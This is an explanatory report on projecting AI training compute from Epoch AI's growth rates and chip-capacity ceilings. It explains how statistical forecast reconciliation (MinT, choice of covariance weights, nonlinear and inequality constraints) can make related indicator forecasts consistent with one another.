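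The rates that Epoch AI published in November 2026 are also consistent with one another. Training costs now grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, which implies that compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x. This agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI measures performance per dollar from 2023 but compute from 2020, and its 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. If costs grew 3.5x a year throughout, compute would have grown 3.7x a year in the first period and about 7x in the second. The performance measure also multiplies each chip's speed by the bit width of the number format, so it does not count a switch from 16 to 8 bits as an improvement. If developers made that switch, compute should have grown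 faster than 5.2x a year.

Purchase prices may be the wrong prices to use, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the newest chips gave buyers more computing power per dollar. The published rates alone don't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

### Estimates that assume the links

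Agreement between two indicators is weak evidence if analysts estimated one from the other using the equation that links them. For example, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* calculates the dollar cost of a run from its training compute and the peak speed of the chips. Cost and compute data produced this way will always satisfy the cost identity.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is more informative because it estimates OpenAI's computing power in two ways. The first divides OpenAI's disclosed power capacity among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. The second divides reported spending on cloud computing by the hourly price of a chip.

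| OpenAI's computing power (H100 equivalents) | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5x | 3.2x |

The two methods give nearly the same level for the end of 2025, and their uncertainty ranges overlap in both years. But their growth rates differ widely, because an error in either year's level directly affects the growth rate. Epoch AI prefers the power-based method because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity directly, whereas a year's spending has to be converted into a rate at the year's end.

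### One run's share of the world's chips

The stock of chips is the ceiling that matters most for training compute. At the rates in *AI in 2030*, one run's share of that stock starts at 2.5% and, if runs don't get longer, grows by 4.5 ÷ 2.3, or 1.96x a year. The time until it reaches 100% is

years = log(1 / share) / (log growth of compute − log growth of capacity)

In base-10 logarithms this is 1.60 / 0.29, or about 5.5 years, which puts the date in early 2031. If runs kept getting 1.4x longer each year, the date would slip to about 2036, though few people expect that.

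Capacity has grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, and its latest figure, in *Data Insights*, is 2.6x. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the latest figure compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, but that measure also depends on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. The 2.6x figure is better for setting a ceiling on training because it measures growth in operations per second.

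The starting share has changed too, because Grok 4 is no longer the largest known run. Heffernan reports that Epoch AI's database, as of October 2026, lists about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the assumptions used above for Grok 4, that takes about 450,000 H100 equivalents running for two months. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, about 25 million H100 equivalents were running in mid-2026, so Astra's share is about 1.8%. The same method gives Grok 4 a share of about 2.5% a year earlier, which matches *AI in 2030*.

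So the share fell in a year when it should have doubled. The largest known run grew only 1.9x in the 14 months between the two models, while capacity grew 2.6x in 12 months. One pair of models is not enough evidence to call this a slowdown in training compute. Grok 4 was large for its time, and Astra used about 25 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B had two years earlier, which is growth of 5x a year. The estimate of Astra's share is also rough. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips, and if the total was close to that number, the run was probably smaller and longer than assumed here.

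The next table repeats the calculation with the 2026 figures and adds two related ceilings.

| Projection | Starting share | Growth of use | Growth of capacity | Time to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, *AI in 2030* rates | 2.5% in late 2025 | 4.5x | 2.3x | 5.5 years (2031) |
| One run, 2026 rates | 1.8% in mid-2026 | 5x | 2.6x | 6.1 years (2032) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI's illustration | 20% at end of 2025 | 4x | 3x | 5.6 years (2031) |
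| OpenAI and Anthropic, latest capacity growth | 20% at end of 2025 | 4x | 2.6x | 3.7 years (2029) |
| One run in the largest data center | 30% in late 2026 | 5x | 3.3x | 2.9 years (2029) |

The dates for a single run are too late because no developer could use every chip in the world for one model. Companies also need chips for experiments and serving users. If one run could take at most a fifth of the world's capacity, it would reach that limit in early 2030.

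The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic cover all uses of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. In its illustration, the two companies' capacity grows a third faster than the world's. Replacing its 3x growth in world capacity with the measured 2.6x brings the date forward by almost two years, so this ceiling is very sensitive to small changes in that rate.

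The last row compares a run of Astra's size with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data center, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3x a year. Runs reach this limit early, but it is also the easiest to avoid, since developers can spread a run over several sites.

Once the leading companies can't gain any more share of the world's computing power, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. The cost identity implies that sustaining 4x annual growth while chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year would require spending on AI chips and data centers to grow about 2.7x a year. Epoch AI suggests perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 as a starting point. Growing 2.7x a year from there, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current annual output.

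## Adjusting forecasts to satisfy linear constraints

National statisticians faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. A country's total income must equal its total expenditure, but statisticians estimate the two from different records and the results rarely match. Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, proposed adjusting all the estimates together by weighted least squares, so that the less reliable ones change more. Weale (2020), in *Balancing the National Accounts*, calls theirs the first paper on the subject and says the calculation was not feasible at the time. It had become feasible by the time of *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984), which describes a set of 262 accounts for 1975, balanced with weights based on subjective judgements of each figure's reliability.

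Forecasting a total and its parts creates the same difficulty. Forecasters have traditionally either forecast only the parts and added them up, or forecast only the total and divided it. For training compute, the first option means multiplying the growth of chip speed, chip numbers and training time while ignoring the measured trend in compute itself. Either approach discards information. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, instead forecast every series separately and used a regression to find the closest set of forecasts that adds up. They weighted the forecasts equally, which avoided having to estimate how the forecast errors are related. Equal weighting is the best choice if the errors also nearly add up. For a total with three parts, it moves each of the four forecasts by a quarter of the gap between the forecast total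 and the sum of the forecast parts.

*Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* (Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2019) reintroduced unequal weights, based on W, the error covariance matrix of the base forecasts. Forecasters can estimate W from past errors. Its diagonal contains the variance of each forecast's error, and the other entries measure how the errors move together. The method uses the linear adjustment that minimizes the sum of expected squared errors while keeping unbiased forecasts unbiased. That sum is the trace (the total of the diagonal) of the reconciled forecasts' error covariance matrix, so the method is called minimum trace, or MinT.

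### Deriving the adjustment

Let ŷ be a column listing the base forecasts and z a column listing the reconciled ones. Each column of the matrix U holds the coefficients of one constraint, and a prime turns columns into rows, so that U′z = 0 states all the constraints at once. The problem is to minimise

(z − ŷ)′ W⁻¹ (z − ŷ), subject to U′z = 0

If the forecast errors are uncorrelated, the expression is the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by that forecast's error variance. Adjusting a reliable forecast therefore adds more to the sum than adjusting an unreliable one by the same amount.

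To handle the constraints, add the term 2λ′U′z, where λ holds one unknown multiplier per constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives W⁻¹(z − ŷ) + Uλ = 0, or

z = ŷ − WUλ

The multipliers must make z coherent. Multiplying both sides by U′ therefore gives 0 = U′ŷ − U′WUλ, so λ = (U′WU)⁻¹U′ŷ. Substituting this into the previous line gives the adjustment:

z = ŷ − WU(U′WU)⁻¹U′ŷ

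The last factor in the formula, U′ŷ, is the gap, the amount by which the base forecasts violate each constraint. U′WU is the variance of that gap, and WU is the covariance of each forecast's error with it. The formula uses the gap to predict each forecast's error, then subtracts the predicted error from the forecast. Doubling every entry of W leaves z unchanged, so only the forecasts' relative reliability matters. If a constraint includes a constant, as compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens does in logarithms, the forecaster first subtracts the constant from the gap.

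The geometry is simplest for two forecasts that should be equal. On a graph with one forecast on each axis, coherent pairs form a diagonal line, and base forecasts that disagree give a point off the line. Equal weights move the point at right angles to the line, to the nearest coherent pair. With unequal variances, the point moves at a slant because the less reliable forecast changes more. With more indicators and constraints, the line becomes a flat surface in more dimensions, but the adjustment is still a projection onto it. *Forecast reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows this for many of the existing methods.

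The constraints needn't form a single tree of totals and parts. *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides* (Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, 2020) applies the formula to 95 Australian series linked by 33 constraints, in which gross domestic product (GDP) is the total of two separate breakdowns. Training compute also has several breakdowns, given by the identities for chips, cost and energy. In logarithms, each identity adds a column to U. Sums such as total data center power become nonlinear in logarithms and need other methods.

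### Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth

Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 is small enough to reconcile by hand. Its median estimates are annual growth of 1.41x in chip speed, 1.69x in the number of chips and 1.53x in training time, which multiply to 3.65x. Training compute itself, measured directly, grew 4.17x a year. Over five years, the direct trend gives growth of about 1,260-fold, twice the roughly 640-fold growth from the parts.

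If compute is listed first and its three parts after it, U is the column (1, −1, −1, −1). The gap in base-10 logarithms is 0.620 − 0.149 − 0.228 − 0.185 = 0.058. The variances come from the published 10th and 90th percentiles, which lie 2.56 standard errors apart if errors in the log growth rates are roughly normal. For the number of chips, the percentiles are 1.50x and 1.91x, or 0.176 and 0.281 in logarithms, so the standard error is 0.105 / 2.56 = 0.041.

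Suppose for now that the four errors are uncorrelated. Each rate is then adjusted by a share of the gap equal to its share of the total variance. The rate for the number of chips has a variance of 0.00168 out of a total of 0.00457, so it rises by 37% of the gap, or 0.021.

| Indicator | Base growth (10th to 90th percentile) | Log growth rate | Standard error | Share of gap | Reconciled growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
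| Chip speed | 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x) | 0.149 | 0.014 | 4% | 1.42x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50x to 1.91x) | 0.228 | 0.041 | 37% | 1.78x |
| Training time | 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x) | 0.185 | 0.038 | 31% | 1.59x |
| Training compute | 4.17x (3.74x to 4.62x) | 0.620 | 0.036 | 28% | 4.02x |

The reconciled rates imply that compute grows about 1,045-fold in five years. This is closer to the direct forecast than to the product of the three parts, because the parts combined are much less certain than the direct measurement. All the adjustments are smaller than one standard error. The gap between the direct forecast and the parts has a standard error of 0.068, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

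### Why the parts did not multiply to the whole

Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Some models have a known chip type but no reported training time, for example, so each growth rate comes from a somewhat different group of models. The arithmetic of regression supports this explanation. The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the data, with weights that depend only on the release dates. If every line were fitted to the same models, and each model's log compute were exactly the sum of the logs of its factors, the factors' slopes would add up to the slope for compute.

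For models with recorded values for all three factors, the product of those factors grew 4.27x a year. Epoch AI finds no significant difference between this and the 4.17x for compute, with a 90% interval of −0.4 to 0.7 for the difference. That test supports the identity, but it does not use the 3.65x figure that creates the gap here.

The breakdown also leaves out utilisation. Estimates are available for only 22 models, and they suggest that utilisation grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Multiplying 3.65x by 1.1 gives 4.01x, which would close about 70% of the gap. But the same factor would raise the 4.27x to 4.7x, well above the measured growth of compute. The models with complete records may be unusual, or the utilisation estimate may be too high, but 22 models are too few to tell.

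Leaving out utilisation amounts to assuming it stays constant. Adding it as a fifth indicator, with a variance taken from its interval, shrinks the gap to 0.017. The reconciled rates become 1.41x for speed, 1.71x for the number of chips, 1.55x for training time, 1.10x for utilisation and 4.13x for compute. In the four-indicator version, much of the upward adjustment to chips and training time was probably due to growth in utilisation.

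### What zero correlation hides

The errors in the four growth rates are almost certainly correlated. Many models appear in several of the fits, and analysts often calculate a model's compute from its chips and training time. One unusually large cluster late in the period can therefore steepen the trends in both chip numbers and compute.

Suppose errors in estimated compute growth have a correlation of 0.5 with errors in chip growth and with errors in training-time growth. Reconciliation then gives 1.43x for speed, 1.82x for chips, 1.62x for time and 4.21x for compute. Compute rises above its direct estimate, even though the product of the original estimates for speed, chips and time was below it. The gap suggests that growth in chips and time was underestimated, and if errors in compute usually go in the same direction, compute growth was probably underestimated too.

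Other correlations lower the result. A developer with more chips can finish a run sooner, so errors in chip numbers and training time might be negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 between those errors alone lowers compute growth to 3.94x a year. Across these two cases, five-year growth in compute ranges from about 950-fold to 1,320-fold, and the higher figure exceeds both original forecasts.

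These correlations are assumptions, but one could estimate them from Epoch AI's 500 bootstrap samples. The published percentiles give only the diagonal of W. The off-diagonal entries would be the covariances of the growth rates across those samples.

Even a complete matrix of this kind would describe only errors in measuring past growth. MinT requires the covariance of forecast errors, which also include errors from future changes in the trends. Training time is the least reliable of the four trends because runs will probably stop getting longer, so a forecaster might triple its standard error. The formula then assigns 80% of the gap to training time and raises its growth to 1.70x a year, even though the forecaster expects that growth to slow. W can represent uncertainty about a forecast but not a belief that it is too high, so a forecaster who believes this has to lower the base forecast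 before reconciling.

### Choosing W when the series are short

Forecasters commonly choose among four versions of W. Equal weights need no estimation. Using variances only requires one number per series and sets all correlations to zero. The full sample matrix takes every variance and covariance from past errors. Covariance shrinkage is a compromise between the last two:

W = λ × (variances only) + (1 − λ) × (full sample matrix)

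Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, not the multiplier in the derivation. The formula leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ. Standard methods estimate λ from the data and give a larger value when the sample covariances are noisy. Shrinking the error covariances in this way is separate from shrinking the growth rates.

The next table applies these choices to the compute example. Its last two rows use the assumed correlations of 0.5 between compute and chip numbers and 0.5 between compute and training time.

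| Choice of W | Chip speed | Number of chips | Training time | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts, no adjustment | 1.41x | 1.69x | 1.53x | 4.17x |
| Equal weights | 1.46x | 1.75x | 1.58x | 4.03x |
| Variances only | 1.42x | 1.78x | 1.59x | 4.02x |
| Full matrix, assumed correlations | 1.43x | 1.82x | 1.62x | 4.21x |
| Shrunken matrix, λ = 0.5 | 1.42x | 1.79x | 1.60x | 4.07x |

Equal weights make little difference to compute but move chip speed, the best-measured rate, by a full standard error.

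The full matrix has p(p + 1)/2 different entries for p series, so it soon becomes too large to estimate. Four indicators require 10 entries, and the 95 Australian series require 4,560. In *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, Steinmeister and Pauly (2024) work with 110 series of semiconductor sales, which require about 6,100 entries, and have as few as 24 observations. There are fewer AI indicators, but their histories are even shorter. If two unrelated indicators have only five yearly errors each, the sample correlation between those errors will fall outside ±0.88 about one time in twenty.

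Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, shows how the best choice depends on the length of the history. In simulations with 43 series and positively correlated errors, these were the average reductions in squared error for forecasts one step ahead:

| Choice of W | 100 past observations | 500 past observations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.3% | 3.7% |
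| Variances only | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| Full sample matrix | 15.1% | 23.5% |
| Shrunken matrix | 17.3% | 23.0% |

The full matrix performed less well on real data. Wickramasuriya also forecast the nights Australians spent away from home, for the country and seven states and territories, starting from ten years of monthly data. The full matrix reduced squared error by 3.7% on the data used for fitting but increased it by 2.5% on new months, evidently because it reflected accidental correlations in the fitting data. On the new months, the shrunken matrix reduced squared error by 0.9%, and using variances alone reduced it by 1.9%.

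Shrinkage is now the usual recommendation, for instance in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), which describes reconciliation software. In Steinmeister and Pauly's simulations, MinT also performed well with series of 15 to 60 observations, some of which they held out for testing. They often got even better results by reconciling one small group of series at a time and repeating until the forecasts stopped changing, because each step then needs only a small covariance matrix.

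The usual shrinkage target may suit AI indicators badly because it has no correlations, while a boom in spending can raise chip numbers, power and compute together. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) instead shrinks toward a matrix in which a few common factors account for the correlations. That seems closer to how AI investment works, although about five yearly observations would hardly be enough to estimate even one factor well.

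According to *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025), there is no standard way to estimate W for forecasts more than one step ahead. Forecasters often assume that all of W grows by the same multiple as the horizon lengthens, and this multiple cancels out of the formula. The assumption holds for random walks with independent yearly shocks if all the indicators have equally long histories. Otherwise the weights should change with the horizon. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, an indicator with 5 past changes has 12% more error variance after one year than an equally volatile indicator with 15, but 50% more after five years. The indicator with the shorter history should therefore receive a growing share of the adjustment.

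With so little data, a forecaster can reasonably set W by judgement, as was done for the British accounts. The variances can come from published intervals, enlarged where those leave out future shocks, and the forecaster can try several plausible correlations. If the reconciled figure changes as much as it did for compute, the range of results is more informative than any one of them.

### When improvement is guaranteed

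If the actual values satisfy the constraints, the reconciled forecasts are always at least as close to them as the base forecasts were, provided the forecaster measures distance with the same W used for the adjustment. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The adjustment is perpendicular, in the sense that W defines, to the surface on which the actual values lie. The squared distance from the base forecasts to the actual values therefore equals the squared length of the adjustment plus the squared distance from the reconciled forecasts to the actual values. This result doesn't require unbiased forecasts or a correct W.

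With equal weights, distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, so the adjustment can never increase the sum of squared errors across all the indicators. In the compute example, these are errors in logarithms. Individual forecasts can still get worse. Suppose the base rates for speed, time and compute turn out to be exactly right, and the number of chips actually grows 1.93x a year instead of 1.69x. Adjusting with equal weights removes a quarter of the error in chips but introduces errors in the three forecasts that were correct. The sum of squared errors still falls by exactly a quarter.

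With any other W, the adjustment can increase the ordinary sum of squared errors in a particular case, and it improves accuracy only on average. Wickramasuriya proves that if the base forecasts are unbiased and W is their true error covariance matrix, MinT does not increase the expected squared error of any series. MinT also does at least as well as equal weights for every series.

If the variances used in the compute example were correct and the errors were uncorrelated, MinT would cut the expected squared error of compute growth by 28%, of chip numbers by 37% and of chip speed by 4%. Each percentage equals that rate's share of the gap. The total expected squared error across the four rates would fall by 31%. Equal weights would lower the total by 25% but would nearly double the expected squared error for chip speed.

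In practice forecasters estimate W, and neither of Wickramasuriya's guarantees covers an estimated matrix, as the tourism forecasts showed. Bias is probably a greater danger for AI indicators, because their trends can change. In simulations, *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts* finds that all the methods it compares do equally poorly when the data are biased. Both guarantees also fail if the constraint is false. If utilisation is rising, growth in compute does not equal the product of speed, chips and time, and making the forecasts satisfy that equation can make them less accurate as a set.

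### Tests on GDP forecasts

The Australian accounts can be used to test reconciliation where the constraints certainly hold. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, forecast each of the 95 series from its own past, beginning with ten years of quarterly data and adding a quarter at a time. They reconciled the forecasts from 94 starting dates using the income and expenditure breakdowns together, then compared them with the actual figures. They did the same for the euro area, using data from 2000 to 2019 on 19 countries, with 669 series and 358 separate constraints. The table gives the reduction in the squared error of their GDP forecasts.

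| GDP forecasts | Equal weights | Variances only | Shrunken matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, one quarter ahead | 4.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Australia, four quarters ahead | 7.9% | 13.2% | 10.8% |
| Euro area, one to four quarters ahead | 14.0% | 41.1% | 21.6% |

Reconciliation improves accuracy, but mostly by modest amounts. A 13.2% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 7% smaller. Reconciling the income and expenditure sides of the Australian accounts together also produced a single GDP forecast, whereas reconciling them separately had produced two.

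In the euro-area results, equal weights also reduced the error for GDP but raised the squared error by more than 30% across the accounts of 12 of the 19 countries, including Malta, Cyprus and Estonia. This is probably because the series are in euros, so an adjustment that is trivial for Germany can be very large for Malta. Using variances alone avoided this and improved the results for every country. Working in base-10 logarithms removes much of the problem for AI indicators, since an adjustment of 0.01 is about 2% whether the indicator is large or small.

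These tests probably overstate how much reconciliation can improve AI forecasts. National accounts satisfy their constraints exactly, and the statisticians had at least 40 quarters of consistent data for every series. AI indicators come from different samples of models, so their growth rates may conflict because of the data rather than forecast error.

### Imposing the constraint while fitting

A forecaster who has the underlying data can build the constraint into the fit. Restricted least squares estimates the four trend lines together and requires the slope for compute to equal the sum of the other three slopes. If b̂ is the column of slopes without the restriction and V is their covariance matrix, the restricted slopes are

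b = b̂ − VU(U′VU)⁻¹U′b̂

This is the reconciliation formula with V in place of W. If the scatter around each line is unrelated to the scatter around the others, fitting each line separately and then reconciling with V gives exactly the same growth rates as the restricted fit. The variances in the compute example came from the uncertainty of the slopes, so that example is already close to a restricted regression.

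The two approaches differ more when records are incomplete. A joint model can apply the identity to each AI model. If a developer reports compute, chip type and number of chips but not training time, the time can be calculated from the identity, given an assumption about utilisation. More AI models can then contribute to every trend, which addresses the missing data that caused the gap. Adjusting afterwards only divides the gap among the growth rates. A joint model can also use the fact that the identity links the heights of the trend lines as well as their growth rates.

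Reconciliation needs much less than fitting a restricted model, because it works with published growth rates and with base forecasts from different methods, such as a fixed line for one indicator, a random walk for another and expert judgement for a third. It also leaves the original disagreement visible, whereas a forecaster who fits only the restricted model never sees how far the data depart from the restriction.

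*Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (Møller, Nystrup and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to estimate the reconciliation weights. For a total with three parts, the method regresses past errors in each part's forecast on past gaps between the forecast total and the sum of the part forecasts. Each part's slope is the share of the gap to add to its forecast. These shares match MinT's when W is the covariance of past errors. The regression also gives a standard error for each share. For AI indicators, five years of past forecasts would provide only five points for each slope, so the standard errors would be large.

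More data would not fix a wrong constraint under either approach. If utilisation grows 1.1x a year and the equation omits it, a longer history narrows the standard errors of the growth rates for chips, speed, time and compute, but the adjustment still spreads the missing 10% a year across them.

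## Non-linear constraints, ceilings and whole probability distributions

Developers divide their computing power between building models and running them for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and about $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models). Total compute is the sum of the compute for these two uses, and the compute for each use is spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. The computation per dollar varies between uses. For example, Epoch AI notes that research experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

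Logarithms turn the products into sums but make the total non-linear. If t and i are the base-10 logarithms of training and inference compute, the logarithm of the total is log(10ᵗ + 10ⁱ). In the original units, the total is linear but the products are not. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in labour statistics, where the unemployment rate is a ratio but the number of unemployed people is a sum over regions.

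On a log scale, a small change in a total is the sum of the changes in its parts, each weighted by that part's share of the total. If training is 60% of the total and inference is 40%, the constraint for a small change has coefficients of 1 for the total, −0.6 for training and −0.4 for inference. These coefficients change with the shares, so the coherent forecasts form a curved surface instead of a flat one.

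### Projecting onto a curved surface

The method of Girolimetto and colleagues moves the base forecasts ŷ to the nearest point z on the surface, measuring distance with the error covariance matrix W as before:

minimise (z − ŷ)′ W⁻¹ (z − ŷ), subject to g(z) = 0

Here g(z) lists the amounts by which z violates each constraint. With one multiplier in λ for each constraint, the same steps as in the linear case give

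z = ŷ − WJλ

This has the same form as the linear solution, with J in place of U. Each column of J holds the slopes of one constraint, such as the 1, −0.6 and −0.4 above. J has to be evaluated at z, which is still unknown, so there is usually no closed-form solution. The software instead replaces the surface with a flat approximation, solves that problem, recalculates the slopes at the new point and repeats until the answer stops changing.

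### Why the guarantee of improvement fails

The guarantee that reconciliation never moves the forecasts further from the actual values, as measured with W, depends on the surface of coherent points being flat. A plane halfway between the base and reconciled forecasts, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the points closer to one from those closer to the other. A flat surface of coherent points runs parallel to this plane, so the actual values always lie on the reconciled forecast's side. A curved surface can cross the plane, in which case the actual values may be closer to the base forecast.

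Girolimetto and colleagues find the point nearest the reconciled forecast where the surface crosses the halfway plane. If the actual values are closer to the reconciled forecast than this point is, reconciliation is certain to help. The distance to this point tends to be larger when the surface curves gently and when the base forecast is far from the surface.

Whether moving the base forecast to the nearest point on the surface reduces the error also depends on which side of the surface the forecast is on. If the surface is shaped like a bowl and the forecast is underneath, the move always reduces the error, because the bowl curves away from the forecast in every direction. If the forecast is inside the bowl, the nearest point may be on the wrong side, and the move can increase the error.

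Good forecasts tend to fall inside the bowl of a curved constraint, as *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) shows with a parabola. Suppose that y always equals x², and that x is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The best separate forecasts are 0 for x and 1 for y, with an average squared error of 1. The nearest points on the parabola are (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). Moving the forecast to either one raises the average squared error to 1.75, because x has the opposite sign half the time.

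Total compute has the same problem. Suppose training and inference have equal central forecasts for five years ahead and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.63 in logarithms, as in the earlier random-walk example. If all the log forecasts are right on average, the forecast for the total is nearly 50% higher than the sum of the training and inference forecasts. A forecaster seeing this gap might conclude that one of the forecasts was wrong, although none is biased.

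In simulations by Nespoli and colleagues, projecting onto a bowl-shaped surface reduced the error in only about a third of cases. For a ratio, Girolimetto and colleagues found that projection improved the forecasts in at least 79% of cases under every setting. The rate was probably higher because their simulated forecasts of the ratio had large errors of their own, which projection can remove.

Nespoli and colleagues also offer a test for deciding whether to reconcile. The forecaster simulates many possible outcomes, moves each onto the surface, and counts how many are closer to the reconciled forecast than to the base forecast. Reconciling only when the proportion exceeded about half reduced the error on most of the surfaces they tried. The test's reliability depends on how realistic the simulated outcomes are, and it doesn't help a forecaster who needs coherent figures and so must reconcile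 whatever the result.

### Results for mortality and unemployment

Girolimetto and colleagues tested their method on death rates for American men from 1969 to 2019 and on monthly Australian unemployment figures from 1992 to 2024. The US data cover deaths, population and their ratio for the country and its nine census divisions. The table shows the change in the typical error (root mean squared error) of the forecast rates, compared with forecasting each series separately.

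| Forecast | Ratio of separate forecasts | Equal weights | Variances only | Shrunken matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortality, 1 year ahead | −50% | −52% | −52% | −52% |
| US mortality, 5 years ahead | −20% | −24% | −25% | −26% |
| US mortality, 10 years ahead | 0% | −4% | −6% | −8% |
| Unemployment, 1 month ahead | Not tested | 0% | −3% | −5% |
| Unemployment, 12 months ahead | Not tested | +7% | −3% | −1% |
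| Unemployment, 24 months ahead | Not tested | +12% | −2% | +1% |

Reconciliation halves the one-year mortality error, but dividing forecast deaths by forecast population achieves nearly all of that improvement, because the direct forecasts of the rates were poor. Reconciliation adds more at ten years, where dividing the forecasts no longer helps.

For unemployment, only the variances-only version improves the rate forecasts at all three horizons. Girolimetto and colleagues write that the other two versions still outperform the base forecasts at 24 months, but their table shows larger errors for both than the base forecasts' errors. Equal weights probably do badly because the data mix percentages with counts of people. AI indicators have short histories, so a forecaster who reconciles them under non-linear constraints should probably start with variances only.

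### How a ceiling changes the other forecasts

A ceiling enters the problem as an inequality, such as training + inference ≤ capacity. If the forecasts are below the ceiling, its multiplier is zero and it has no effect. If they exceed it, the multiplier is positive and the ceiling acts like an equation.

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has a fixed capacity of 100 units of compute a year. The base forecast for training starts at 20 units and doubles each year, while the one for inference starts at 10 and triples. On a log scale, the inference forecast has twice the standard error of the training forecast, and so four times the variance.

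| Year | Training, base | Inference, base | Total, base | Training, adjusted | Inference, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 160 | 270 | 430 | 64 | 36 |

In year 2 the base forecasts exceed capacity by 70 units. On the log scale, each forecast falls in proportion to its variance times its share of the total. The first linear approximation uses the base shares of 47% and 53% and gives 66 units for training and 39 for inference, which add up to 105, still above capacity. Repeating the step with the new shares gives 59.6 and 40.4.

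Any forecast linked to these two then has to change as well. If inference compute is the number of tokens served times the compute per token, and the two factors are equally uncertain, each must fall a third below its base forecast. If the developer has already committed to 80 units of training compute, the forecaster can hold that figure fixed, and inference falls to 20. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) describes how to hold forecasts fixed in this way.

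A weakness of the method appears in year 3, when the adjusted forecast for inference falls from 40 units to 36 even though its base forecast tripled. When the base forecasts total far more than the ceiling, the weights largely determine how much capacity each use gets, and the weights represent forecast errors rather than what the developer would choose. A forecaster then needs a view about the developer's priorities, such as whether it would delay a training run to serve paying customers.

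If the actual values obey a ceiling on the sum, moving a forecast that breaks the ceiling to the nearest allowed point always brings it closer to those values, with distance measured by W. This is because the allowed combinations of training and inference form a convex region, even on a log scale. A curved equation lacks this advantage.

The adjustment introduces bias, because a ceiling can only lower a forecast. *Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts* (2022) makes this point about the opposite limit, a floor of zero. Most research on inequality constraints concerns such floors, since ordinary reconciliation can produce negative sales or tourist numbers even when every base forecast is positive. Reconciliation could similarly raise a base forecast of 90% utilisation above 100%.

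If a forecast crosses its limit, cutting it back to that limit generally makes the forecasts incoherent again, as Girolimetto (2025) points out in *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation*. One remedy is to fix that forecast at its limit and reconcile the others around it, repeating if another then crosses a limit. Another is to give a solver all the equations and limits at once.

It is also fast to adjust the forecasts to satisfy the equations, then the limits, and repeat. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than four billion retail forecasts. But this method may end at an allowed point that isn't the nearest to the original forecasts. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant that carries forward a correction from each step, does converge to the nearest allowed point.

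Imposing limits on forecasts does not necessarily make them much more accurate. In *Optimal Non-negative Forecast Reconciliation*, Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2019) found that requiring forecasts to be non-negative slightly improved accuracy for the most detailed series and slightly reduced it for the totals. The effect should be larger for AI compute, where five-year forecasts can be several times higher than a ceiling.

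### Why separate intervals misstate the uncertainty

So far each forecast has been a single number. A forecaster who publishes an interval for each indicator has described the indicators separately, but the uncertainty of their product also depends on how their errors move together. For two factors, in logarithms,

variance of the product = variance of the first + variance of the second + 2 × covariance

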